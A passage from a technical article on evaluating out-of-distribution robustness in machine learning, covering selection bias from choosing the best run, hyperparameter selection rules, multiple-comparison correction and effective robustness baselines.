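| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

The estimated spread between runs at the new hospital was 3.0 points, so the best of 20 runs would be about 5.6 points more accurate there than the average run. By choosing that run, the group would have gained more than twice B's lead over A without changing the recipe.

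Candidates usually differ in quality, but the inflation still has a limit. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that the winner's score exceeds its true mean by at most $s\sqrt{2\ln k}$ on average, where $s$ is the size of the noise in each score and $k$ is the number of candidates. For 20 candidates and a noise of 3 points, the limit is 7.3 points. Averaging ten runs of each candidate would reduce $s$ to 0.95 points and the expected inflation among 20 equal candidates to 1.8 points.

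A confidence interval centered on the winner's inflated score has the same upward bias. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the scores of tuned systems built on 11 open-weight language models with reference values from simulation, and found that the winners' scores were consistently too high.

### Why the same search misleads more under a shift

Choosing the best score inflates the result in proportion to the spread of the scores, and a distribution shift often increases that spread. BERT's standard deviation across seeds is 0.24 points on MNLI and 3.76 on the numerical stress test, so the best of 20 seeds would score about 0.4 points above the average on MNLI and 7.0 points above it on the stress test.

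In-distribution, a larger test set also helps. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect on 2,047 datasets and found that reporting the best of 10 seeds raised the AUC by 0.016 on average, and the best of 100 by 0.026. The ratio between the two is almost exactly what the table above predicts. The paper attributes the whole gain to noise that shrinks with the square root of the dataset's size, and reports that it effectively vanishes at 5,000 examples. (The square-root rule alone would still leave about 0.010 there, given 0.016 at the median size of 1,900.)

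Under a shift, a larger test set removes only the sampling error. The chosen run would keep most of its lead at the new hospital because its true accuracy there is high. But a reader who trains recipe B again will probably get an average run, and even the chosen run would lose most of its advantage at the next hospital if seeds behave as they did in Jordan's ImageNet runs.

### Three rules for choosing

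Every recipe has settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers must choose before training. These are called hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that an algorithm for unfamiliar environments is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its hyperparameters. Their software, DomainBed, implements three rules for choosing them.

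| Rule | Data that decide the choice | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | Held-back examples from the training environments | New data resemble the training data |
| Leave-one-environment-out | Each training environment in turn, scored by a model trained on the others | All environments come from one population |
| Test-environment validation | Labeled examples from the test environment | Someone has such examples |

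Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the third rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They include it to estimate what a better rule could achieve. They limit it to 20 evaluations on the test environment per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting, and do not use it to choose among checkpoints.

Oracle selection uses a fifth of the test environment's data to choose a model, and the final score is computed on the other four fifths. Doing well by chance on the selection examples therefore doesn't raise a model's final score. Being suited to this particular environment does raise it, but may not help in another environment.

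*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends test-environment selection as more realistic, because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from its new environment. That is plausible for a hospital, but a hospital with labeled patches could also train on them, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out. A fair comparison would therefore be with plain training that includes those patches. The results would also be weak evidence of how a model would perform at a hospital that has no labels yet.

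### Plain training with equal tuning

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets. One was empirical risk minimization (ERM), or plain training, which pools the data from all training environments and minimizes the average error. The other eight included IRM, CORAL and Group DRO. For every algorithm and test environment, they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters. They then repeated the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which required training 45,900 networks. Error bars from seeds alone would not show whether a method did better because its hyperparameter search was lucky.

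The table gives average OOD accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Rule for choosing | ERM | IRM | Best of the eight alternatives | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% | 61.1% |
| Test-environment validation | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 68.2% |

No alternative beat plain training by as much as one point under any selection rule, even though each figure for the best alternative is the highest of eight. Comparing methods chosen by different rules would have produced a larger gain. IRM chosen on the test environment leads ERM chosen on the training environments by 2.2 points, but when both are chosen by the same rule, the difference is −1.0 or +0.3, depending on the rule.

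Most of IRM's gain from the oracle comes from Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose color predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test environment. IRM reached 70.2% there with the oracle, compared with 58.5% for ERM, but both scored about 52% with training-environment validation. Some of IRM's settings worked well, but validation data from the training environments could not identify them. Colored MNIST also accounts for most of the apparent weakness of the leave-one-environment-out rule. Without that dataset, the rule's deficit for ERM shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8.

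An apparent exception on a single dataset can be weak evidence of a real gain. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects pictured in four styles, the method Mixup scored 69.0% with a standard error of 0.1, against 67.5% with a standard error of 0.5 for ERM. The difference is 2.9 standard errors, but a standard error estimated from three repetitions is very imprecise, and a t-test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.1. This comparison is also one of 56 with ERM under this rule.

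ERM in DomainBed also scored higher than the best published results on four datasets, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, stronger image augmentation and careful tuning were responsible, along with more training data on one dataset. They say this doesn't refute the earlier methods, which might improve with the same changes. But when a new method beats a poorly tuned baseline, readers cannot tell from the gain alone which part of the new recipe produced it.

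### What re-runs and newer methods show

Later studies support the 2020 finding about training objectives, but not the stronger claim that nothing beats plain training (ERM). In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran 410,400 experiments on models that infer a person's activity from a phone's motion sensors. None of 12 alternative objectives was significantly better than ERM overall, either on new datasets or with the phone in a new position on the body. An architecture change called DDG added a significant 1.4 points on new datasets. The best combinations of objective, pretraining and architecture gained 2.9 points on new datasets and 4.9 in new positions.

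Those two figures are probably too high, because Napoli and Borin ranked the 260 combinations by accuracy in the test environments, although they chose each combination's hyperparameters without test data. If all 260 were equally good, the best would still score about 2.8 standard deviations above the average by chance. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the effect, since the ten best combinations on new datasets all included DDG.

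*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight specialized methods on data that combine several signals, such as video and sound. Each method got its default settings plus 10 random trials, and the final scores are averages over three seeds. The paper concludes that the methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM, but its results for one method, MOOSA, look better than that. MOOSA beat ERM in all ten of the average accuracies reported for models trained on several environments. The gains ranged from 1.0 point on sentiment analysis to 8.3 points on detecting faults in motors, and on motor faults MOOSA beat ERM in each of the four test environments.

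The ten comparisons are not independent, because eight of them reuse two action-recognition datasets with different combinations of signals. Even so, if the eight methods were equally good, chance would rarely give one of them such a consistent lead. Other methods' ranks varied across datasets. For example, MBCD had the highest average in two of the four comparisons on a set of kitchen videos but was the only method below ERM on the motors.

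Some published gains shrink when another group repeats the experiment. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists published and reproduced scores for Terra Incognita, a dataset of photographs from wildlife cameras at four locations. The published accuracy is 46.1% for plain training (ERM) and 56.4% for IB-ERM, which adds a penalty to it. The reproduced accuracy is 49.0% for ERM and 50.3% for IB-ERM, so IB-ERM's lead fell from 10.3 points to 1.3.

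ERM's score on this dataset also depends on who ran it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 47.2%, and *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) reports 47.8%. A new method's gain over ERM could vary by up to three points depending on which ERM result it cites. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) avoids this by running ERM under the same protocol as the new method.

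*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* reports 53.7% on Terra Incognita, 5.9 points above ERM but only 0.8 above the best earlier method. Gains can also depend on the training setup. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method beat ERM by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets when the pretrained network stayed fixed. When the whole network was trainable, the new method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1% on the one environment tested. That environment was ordinary photographs, on which ERM already scored 93.2% with a fixed network, so there was little room for a difference.

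### When ID validation is a weak guide

Choosing by ID validation keeps the shifted test set out of the decision, so the chosen model's OOD score isn't inflated. Whether the choice helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between ID and OOD accuracy among the candidates. If both are normally distributed, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of OOD accuracy and $e_k$ is the number of standard deviations from the table above, picking the best of $k$ by ID score raises OOD accuracy by an average of

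$$\rho\, e_k\, \sigma$$

With 20 candidates and a standard deviation of 3 points, a correlation of 0.95 produces a gain of 5.3 points, and a correlation of 0.1 produces a gain of 0.6. At a correlation of 0.1, the choice is close to random, and the chosen model's OOD accuracy varies almost as much as a single run's.

Zhou and colleagues measured such correlations among the checkpoints of each training run. Accuracies on MNLI and other standard validation sets had rank correlations above 0.95 with each other, but much lower ones with accuracies on shifted sets, especially the numerical stress test. Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) note in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the relation between standard and shifted accuracy is even negative on Colored MNIST.

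Zhou and colleagues tested whether the results would be more stable if they chose checkpoints using examples from the shifted sets themselves. They split each of 12 shifted sets, using 80% of the examples to choose a checkpoint from each BERT run and the remaining 20% to test it. The table compares these results with those from choosing checkpoints on MNLI, using ten seeds, and gives standard deviations in brackets.

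| Test set | Chosen on MNLI | Chosen on the shifted set |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 61.6% (1.57) | 64.3% (1.51) |
| Stress test, numerical | 41.1% (3.49) | 48.2% (2.64) |
| Stress test, word overlap | 59.9% (0.88) | 66.0% (2.70) |
| EQUATE, synthetic | 41.3% (3.19) | 47.6% (1.86) |
| EQUATE, natural | 60.1% (1.06) | 61.2% (1.18) |

The averages rose by six or seven points on three of the sets, but the spread between seeds fell on five of the 12 sets and rose on the other seven. Most of these changes in spread are within the error of a standard deviation estimated from ten runs, though that error does not easily explain the tripling for word overlap. Choosing the best checkpoint of each run evidently does not make the runs alike. The higher averages may also overstate the gain on new sentences, because examples from the same template can fall into both parts of a split.

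ID validation is more useful when the candidates differ widely. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained image models with 64 hyperparameter settings on each of eight tasks. The average rank correlation between validation accuracy on the training environments and OOD accuracy was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.94 on another. The setting selected by validation accuracy was on average 0.9 points less accurate than the best of the 64. Validation easily rules out bad learning rates, but it can still rank the few strongest settings in the wrong order.

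Zaveri then tried to improve on it with a rule he designed after looking at the test results for these eight tasks. The rule keeps the 16 best settings by ordinary validation and picks the one with high and even accuracy across left-out training environments. He then tested the rule unchanged on 14 environments from two other datasets. In all 14 it found a setting with a better robustness score on the training environments, but OOD accuracy improved in only five. The average change in OOD accuracy was +0.1 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +1.0. In 11 of the 14, the sign of the difference depended on the seed.

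Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule based only on the training environments can always pick the most accurate checkpoint. If two checkpoints classify an input differently, one possible environment contains only that input with the first checkpoint's label, and another contains only that input with the second's. The training data are the same in both cases, so the rule picks the same checkpoint and is wrong in one of them. Real environments are less extreme, and a rule can still work well for shifts of a known kind. Their own rule considers the checkpoints with nearly the best validation accuracy and picks the one with the most reliable probabilities. It changed OOD accuracy by +0.2 points over 360 runs, with an interval that includes zero.

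### Unequal tuning budgets

If a research group tries 20 settings of its own method and five of the baseline, and chooses the best of each by OOD score, the selection alone favors the new method. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected advantage is 5.6 − 3.5 = 2.1 points (from the table of expected maxima), almost as large as B's lead.

The choice of settings to search can matter as much as the number searched. Naganuma and colleagues attribute contradictory findings about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights, to differences in this choice. The popular optimizer Adam has a setting $\epsilon$ that is usually small. When $\epsilon$ is very large, Adam becomes gradient descent with momentum, a simpler method. A study that searches over all values of $\epsilon$ is therefore unlikely to find Adam worse than that method, but a study that keeps the default value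 could.

Giving every method the same small number of tuning trials probably favors simpler methods, because a method with several sensitive settings needs more trials than plain training does. *Moment Alignment* reduces DomainBed's 20 trials to five for every algorithm and argues that the restriction affects all of them equally, which is doubtful for this reason.

### One public test set and many comparisons

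Even if researchers publish every result, picking the best one across groups can produce an apparent gain. If 20 groups each propose a method exactly as good as plain training and measure it with a standard error of 0.5 points, the best of the 20 will appear about 0.9 points better. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that this happens even if everyone tests a fixed set of models once on unseen tasks, because sorting by score favors lucky models as well as good ones.

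Repeated use of a benchmark makes the problem worse, because researchers see the results and adjust their methods to the same test environments. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a possible defense from differential privacy, in which the benchmark adds random noise to each accuracy before reporting it, making it harder to tune a method to quirks of the test data. Zaveri's approach of freezing a method and then testing it on untouched datasets is simpler, but uses up a new dataset each time.

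Statistical tests also need a correction when there are many comparisons. With a threshold of 5%, 20 independent comparisons between equally good models have a 64% chance ($1-0.95^{20}$) of producing at least one significant difference. Holm's method keeps that chance at 5% or less. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

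Suppose the group compares five variants of recipe B with A.

| Variant | p-value | Holm's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Significant |
| B1 | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| B5 | 0.020 | 0.0167 | Not significant, stop |
| B2 | 0.030 | | Not significant |
| B4 | 0.400 | | Not significant |

Without a correction, four variants would count as better than A. Under the cruder Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.05/5 = 0.01 for all five comparisons, only B3 would.

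Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. If $m_0$ of the $m$ variants are truly no better than A, at most $m-m_0$ others can come before the first of them in the sorted list, so its threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the $m_0$ p-values to be no larger than $0.05/m_0$, and the chance of that is at most $m_0 \times 0.05/m_0$, or 5%.

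Zaveri used the method in an earlier experiment on product reviews, with ten repetitions and two secondary tests. A validation rule that gave extra weight to the worst left-out environment lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.0039. That is twice the smallest value his test can produce with ten repetitions, so accuracy fell in all ten.

For the correction to be valid, $m$ must count every variant the group tried. If the group tried 15 more variants and dropped them after a first look, $m$ is 20, the first threshold is 0.0025, and not even B3 passes. Holm's method also does not adjust the estimated differences, so if B3 was partly lucky, its estimated advantage over A remains too large even when the difference is real.

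## In-distribution accuracy as the baseline

Holm's method can show that variant B3 has higher OOD accuracy than A, but not that B3 is more robust to the shift. B3 may simply classify all data better, including the new hospital's. The two models at the start of the example had equal ID accuracy, which ruled out this explanation. When a new recipe raises both ID and OOD accuracy, researchers need to know how much an ordinary improvement in ID accuracy would have raised OOD accuracy.

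Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two invented models. One scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and the other 90% ID and 76% OOD. The second model has higher OOD accuracy but loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues call ID accuracy a confounder because it raises OOD accuracy without making a model more robust. To remove its influence, they compare each model with ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. This works only if the OOD accuracy of ordinary models varies predictably with their ID accuracy.

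### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues tested how regular that relation is. They trained more than 3,000 models, including convolutional networks, transformers, random forests, nearest-neighbor classifiers and logistic regression. For each shift, they plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy, rescaled both axes, and fitted a straight line.

| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ of the line | Models |
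|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photographs meant to match | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | New lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
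| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10.2, in-distribution accuracy explains 99.7% of the variance in out-of-distribution accuracy. Nearly every model loses accuracy under the shift, but models with the same in-distribution accuracy lose about the same amount.

Many ordinary improvements move a model along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues varied model size, regularization, optimizer, training length and the share of the data used for training, from 1% to 80%. The models stayed on the same line ($R^2 = 0.99$). A recipe that gains OOD accuracy only by training longer, or on more data of the same kind, therefore produces a model with the OOD accuracy that its ID accuracy predicts.

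### The probit scale

These relations become straight lines when accuracies are rescaled with the probit. The probit of an accuracy $a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, is the number $z$ such that a standard normal variable falls below $z$ with probability $a$. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2. Accuracies cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line on the ordinary scale would have to stop or bend near the top. The probit stretches that region, making the step from 98% to 99% more than twice as long as the step from 90% to 92%. Taori and colleagues used the logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which has nearly the same effect.

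Miller and colleagues also prove that a line on the probit scale appears in a simple case. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and the numbers vary normally around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, so it is right whenever $y\,\theta\cdot x$ is positive. That product is normal with mean $\theta\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert$, which gives

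$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Now let the shift replace $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ with $\gamma\sigma$. The same calculation gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

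The slope $\alpha/\gamma$ is the same for every classifier. The last term depends on how well a classifier's weights line up with the shift. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and all classifiers fall close to one line.

According to the proof, the line should also break down if the noise changes shape or if the classifier depends on $\Delta$, which can happen when the pretraining data contain information about the shift. Miller and colleagues tested the condition on noise by adding two kinds of random noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line fit poorly when the noise was equally strong in all directions ($R^2 = 0.44$) and much better when it had the same covariance as the images ($R^2 = 0.93$). This is good evidence that covariance matters, although real images and neural networks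 are far more complicated than the theory.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the accuracy that the line predicts for it. If the line has slope $w$ and intercept $b$ on the probit scale, the prediction for ID accuracy $x$ and the effective robustness $\rho$ of a model are

$$\beta(x) = \Phi\big(w\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b\big), \qquad \rho = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})$$

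Suppose that ordinary models follow the line $\text{probit(OOD)} = 0.9\,\text{probit(ID)} - 0.6$. The predictions for ID accuracies of 90% and 92% are

| ID accuracy | Its probit | 0.9 × probit − 0.6 | Predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.553 | 71.0% |
| 92% | 1.405 | 0.665 | 74.7% |

A new method raises ID accuracy from 90% to 92% and OOD accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%. The line predicts an OOD gain of 3.7 points for any method that reaches 92% ID accuracy, so the new method's effective robustness is −0.2 points, even though a 3.5-point OOD gain looks like robustness beside a 2-point ID gain. If the method had reached 74.5% OOD accuracy while its ID accuracy stayed at 90%, its effective robustness would be +3.5 points.

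Someone who has to use the model should still prefer 74.5% to 71.0%. The residual helps explain the gain and predict whether other ways of raising ID accuracy would do as well. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) points out that a model that is far above the line, and so has a high residual, may still have low OOD accuracy compared with other models. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy when a researcher adds a method to a given model. Their tests on neighboring video frames show why both numbers are necessary. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, produced an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on one set of videos. Its average relative robustness was −8.5 points for ResNet-50 models, so the training had lowered ID accuracy enough to lower OOD accuracy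 too.

Among the 204 ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues tested, few had both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness, and none had large values of both. Among the more accurate models, those above the trend line on new datasets were mainly ones trained on much more data, and three examples were only 1.1 to 2.1 points above it. Another model trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line. Training on random subsets of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so the diversity of the extra data may matter more than its amount.

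Researchers have since used the same baseline for language models. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) fits the line to fully fine-tuned models and measures how far other models lie above it. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether language models that do well on one OOD dataset also do well on another. It first removes the part of each score that ID performance predicts, because otherwise the correlation would mostly reflect that better models score higher on both datasets.

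### Noise in the residual

Effective robustness is a difference between a noisy score and a prediction that is itself uncertain. The prediction depends on measured ID accuracy, and an error there passes through the slope of the curve $\beta$. On the ordinary accuracy scale, with $\phi$ for the normal density, that slope is

$$m = w\,\frac{\phi\big(w\,\Phi^{-1}(x)+b\big)}{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(x)\big)}$$

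For the example line it is 1.9 at an ID accuracy of 92%, so an ID score that is one point too high raises the prediction by 1.9 points and lowers the residual by as much. At 99% it is 4.4. If the line itself is exactly right and the ID and OOD examples are independent, the standard error of the residual is

$$\text{SE}(\rho) = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{OOD}}^2 + m^2\,\text{SE}_{\text{ID}}^2}$$

With 1,000 OOD examples and 10,000 ID examples, the standard error of the new method's effective robustness is 1.5 points. The interval runs from about −3.1 to +2.7 points, so the data provide no evidence of added robustness but cannot exclude a useful amount. With only 1,000 ID examples, the standard error would be 2.2 points, more than half of it from the ID side. These figures are somewhat too large if the reference models were evaluated on the same test examples, because part of the error then cancels,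 as in a paired comparison, although differences between seeds don't.

The line is also an estimate. Suppose the group fits it to ten ordinary models whose ID accuracies lie mostly between 77% and 91%, and these models scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05 probit units, or about 1.6 points of OOD accuracy. If $s$ is this scatter and $z$ is the new model's ID probit, the standard error of the line at $z$ is

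$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)^2}}$$

At 92% in-distribution accuracy, the 95% interval for the line runs from 72.8% to 76.5%. An ordinary eleventh model would also scatter around the line. Including this scatter adds 1 under the square root and widens the interval to about 70.4% to 78.6%. A method that reaches 77% would be above the first interval but within the normal range for a single model. With 200 reference models, this range would shrink only to about 71.4% to 77.8%, because the scatter remains. The shaded band that Taori and colleagues draw around their lines covers only the uncertainty of the line, so a model just outside it isn't necessarily unusual.

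The uncertainty grows outside the range of the reference models, where new methods often fall. Two lines with slopes of 0.9 and 1.0 that agree at an ID accuracy of 85% predict OOD accuracies of 86.3% and 88.0% at an ID accuracy of 97%. The example line also gives implausible predictions at low ID accuracies. At 50%, it predicts an OOD accuracy of 27%, which is worse than guessing between two classes.

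Noise in the reference models' ID scores also causes a bias. It flattens the fitted line by making some models appear farther from the average than they are. If a tenth of the variance in their measured ID probits is noise, a true slope of 0.9 becomes 0.81 on average. A new model half a probit unit above the average would then seem about 1.4 points more robust than it is. The effect is negligible when the models range from very bad to very good, but can be serious when they have similar ID accuracy.

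The baseline may also not be a straight line. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on it. Above that level, each additional point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A, so an error of half a point in ID accuracy shifts the prediction by at least four points. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) tested a classifier made from an image generator and found much higher accuracy on ImageNet-A than its ID accuracy predicts. It found no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet, so the claim of greater robustness depends on ImageNet-A, which has the steepest baseline of the three.

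### Ratios and matched checkpoints

Some researchers use "effective robustness" to mean something else. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026), for example, uses it for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. This ratio doesn't remove the effect of general improvement. Two ordinary models on the example line, with ID accuracies of 90% and 92%, have ratios of 0.79 and 0.81. The better model therefore looks more robust, although neither has any effective robustness in the original sense.

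The choice changed the sign of some of Ponnock's results. He compared two ways of using a pretrained image network: fine-tuning, which starts from the pretrained weights, and attention transfer, which trains a new network to copy only the pretrained network's attention maps. These maps determine which parts of an image the network combines. The table gives fine-tuning's lead over attention transfer when an early-stopping rule ended the training, with three seeds for each method.

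| Seed | ID accuracy, fine-tuning | ID accuracy, attention transfer | Lead in the ratio | Lead in the residual (probit units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 82.5% | +0.058 | −0.018 |
| 1 | 89.0% | 86.1% | +0.032 | −0.012 |
| 2 | 89.3% | 88.0% | +0.018 | +0.053 |

Fine-tuning was more robust by the ratio with every seed, but less robust by the residual with the two seeds for which its ID accuracy was much higher. Across 15 attention-transfer runs, some with an added penalty, robustness correlated with training length at +0.98 when measured by the ratio and between −0.56 and −0.85 when measured by the residual, depending on which models set the baseline. Longer training raised OOD accuracy, but by less than the line predicts from the rise in ID accuracy. Ponnock computed the residuals after the main analysis and cautions that 24 models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3% are too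 few and too similar to determine the line well.

Two models with equal ID accuracy can be compared without the line, because any baseline predicts the same OOD accuracy for both. The residual and the ratio then rank them in the same order. Ponnock saved checkpoints throughout training, which made such pairs easy to find. At ID accuracies of about 88%, fine-tuning's ratio minus attention transfer's was +0.004, −0.003 and +0.005 for the three seeds. Fine-tuning's clear advantage in the first comparison had come mostly from stopping the attention-transfer runs too early.

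Matching models by ID accuracy can also introduce errors. At an ID accuracy of about 82.5%, the ratios of the three attention-transfer seeds differed by up to 0.043, much more than the methods differed at 88%. A checkpoint from the middle of a run can also differ from a finished model of the same accuracy. Ponnock compared two fine-tuned models with ID accuracies of 87.1% and 87.2%, one partway through its schedule and one at the end of a shorter schedule, and their ratios differed by 0.020. Researchers who match an early checkpoint of a good method with the final checkpoint of a weaker one may therefore be measuring the stage of training.

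### Models with different training data

Every version of this baseline assumes that the models share an ID distribution. CLIP and similar models are trained on captioned web images, and no standard test set represents that distribution. Early studies of CLIP used ImageNet as the ID set anyway and reported large gains in effective robustness.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of ID set can decide the result. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned images, and tested them all on ImageNet-V2. With ImageNet as the ID set, the YFCC models were mostly above the line of the ImageNet models and seemed more robust. With held-out YFCC images as the ID set, the ImageNet models seemed more robust. In both cases, the models that seemed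 more robust were those whose training data the ID set did not represent. They scored low on the ID set, so the line predicted a low OOD accuracy, which they exceeded.

Shi and colleagues replace the line with a plane that uses accuracy on both ID sets:

$$\text{logit}(\text{OOD}) = w_1\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}_1) + w_2\,\text{logit}(\text{ID}_2) + b$$

They also fitted such a plane to 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or mixtures of the two. On CIFAR-10.2, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points when CIFAR-10 was the only ID test set, and 0.6 points when ImageNet was included too. Including ImageNet also raised $R^2$ from 0.981 to 0.996. The gains of CLIP-like models also shrank when the baseline included a test set similar to their training data.

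The plane measures something narrower than the line does, because it removes any advantage that comes with higher accuracy on the second training distribution. If web images make a model more robust by showing it more varied scenes, some of that benefit may disappear from the residual. This is appropriate for judging a training method, but a user who only wants a robust model doesn't care whether the method or the data made it robust. The plane also requires many reference models and a labeled test set for each training distribution, and Shi and colleagues handled only two distributions at a time. If a developer doesn't disclose the training data, outsiders can't build the right ID set.

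Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images follow the same line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy as models trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, pretrained networks follow a different line, and the strength of weight decay during fine-tuning also affects the relation. A researcher who fits the baseline to models trained from scratch could therefore mistake the effect of pretraining for an advantage of a new method.

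### Inverse correlations

At the test hospital in Camelyon17, ID accuracy explains less than half of the variance in OOD accuracy, so a residual from the line there says little about a method. On some datasets, better ID accuracy even goes with worse OOD accuracy. Suppose that the bird classifier described earlier is right on 90% of photographs everywhere when it uses shape, and on 95% of the training distribution but 50% of the shifted photographs when it uses background. If it follows the background on a share $s$ of photographs chosen at random and shape on the rest, its accuracies are

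$$\text{ID} = 90 + 5s, \qquad \text{OOD} = 90 - 40s$$

For every point of in-distribution (ID) accuracy the model gains by using the background, it loses eight points of out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Training and choosing a model by ID validation both favor using the background.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for this pattern in Camelyon17. They took ten networks trained with different seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten seeds for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer retraining was associated with slightly higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. They then trained thousands more last layers with a penalty that made them rely on different features. Across these layers, which covered a wider range of accuracies, OOD accuracy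 often rose with ID accuracy at first, then fell as ID accuracy approached its maximum.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse correlations between ID and OOD accuracy because of the models they sampled. When they kept only the normally trained last layers after ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band and the inverse correlation was no longer visible. A study that keeps only the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy from each run leaves out models with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy. They found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, including one of research abstracts from different periods and one of birds whose usual backgrounds are swapped in the test set.

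These results are consistent with the finding that ID validation rules out bad settings, because both accuracies can rise together over a wide range of models but move in opposite directions among the best few percent. They also mean that a line fitted to models chosen for high ID accuracy is not an upper limit on the OOD accuracy of other models. A model with slightly lower ID accuracy and much higher OOD accuracy would have a large positive residual that reflects a real advantage. Such a model is harder to find because one has to know which loss of ID accuracy is worth accepting, and Teney and colleagues acknowledge that no method reliably identifies models with high OOD accuracy.

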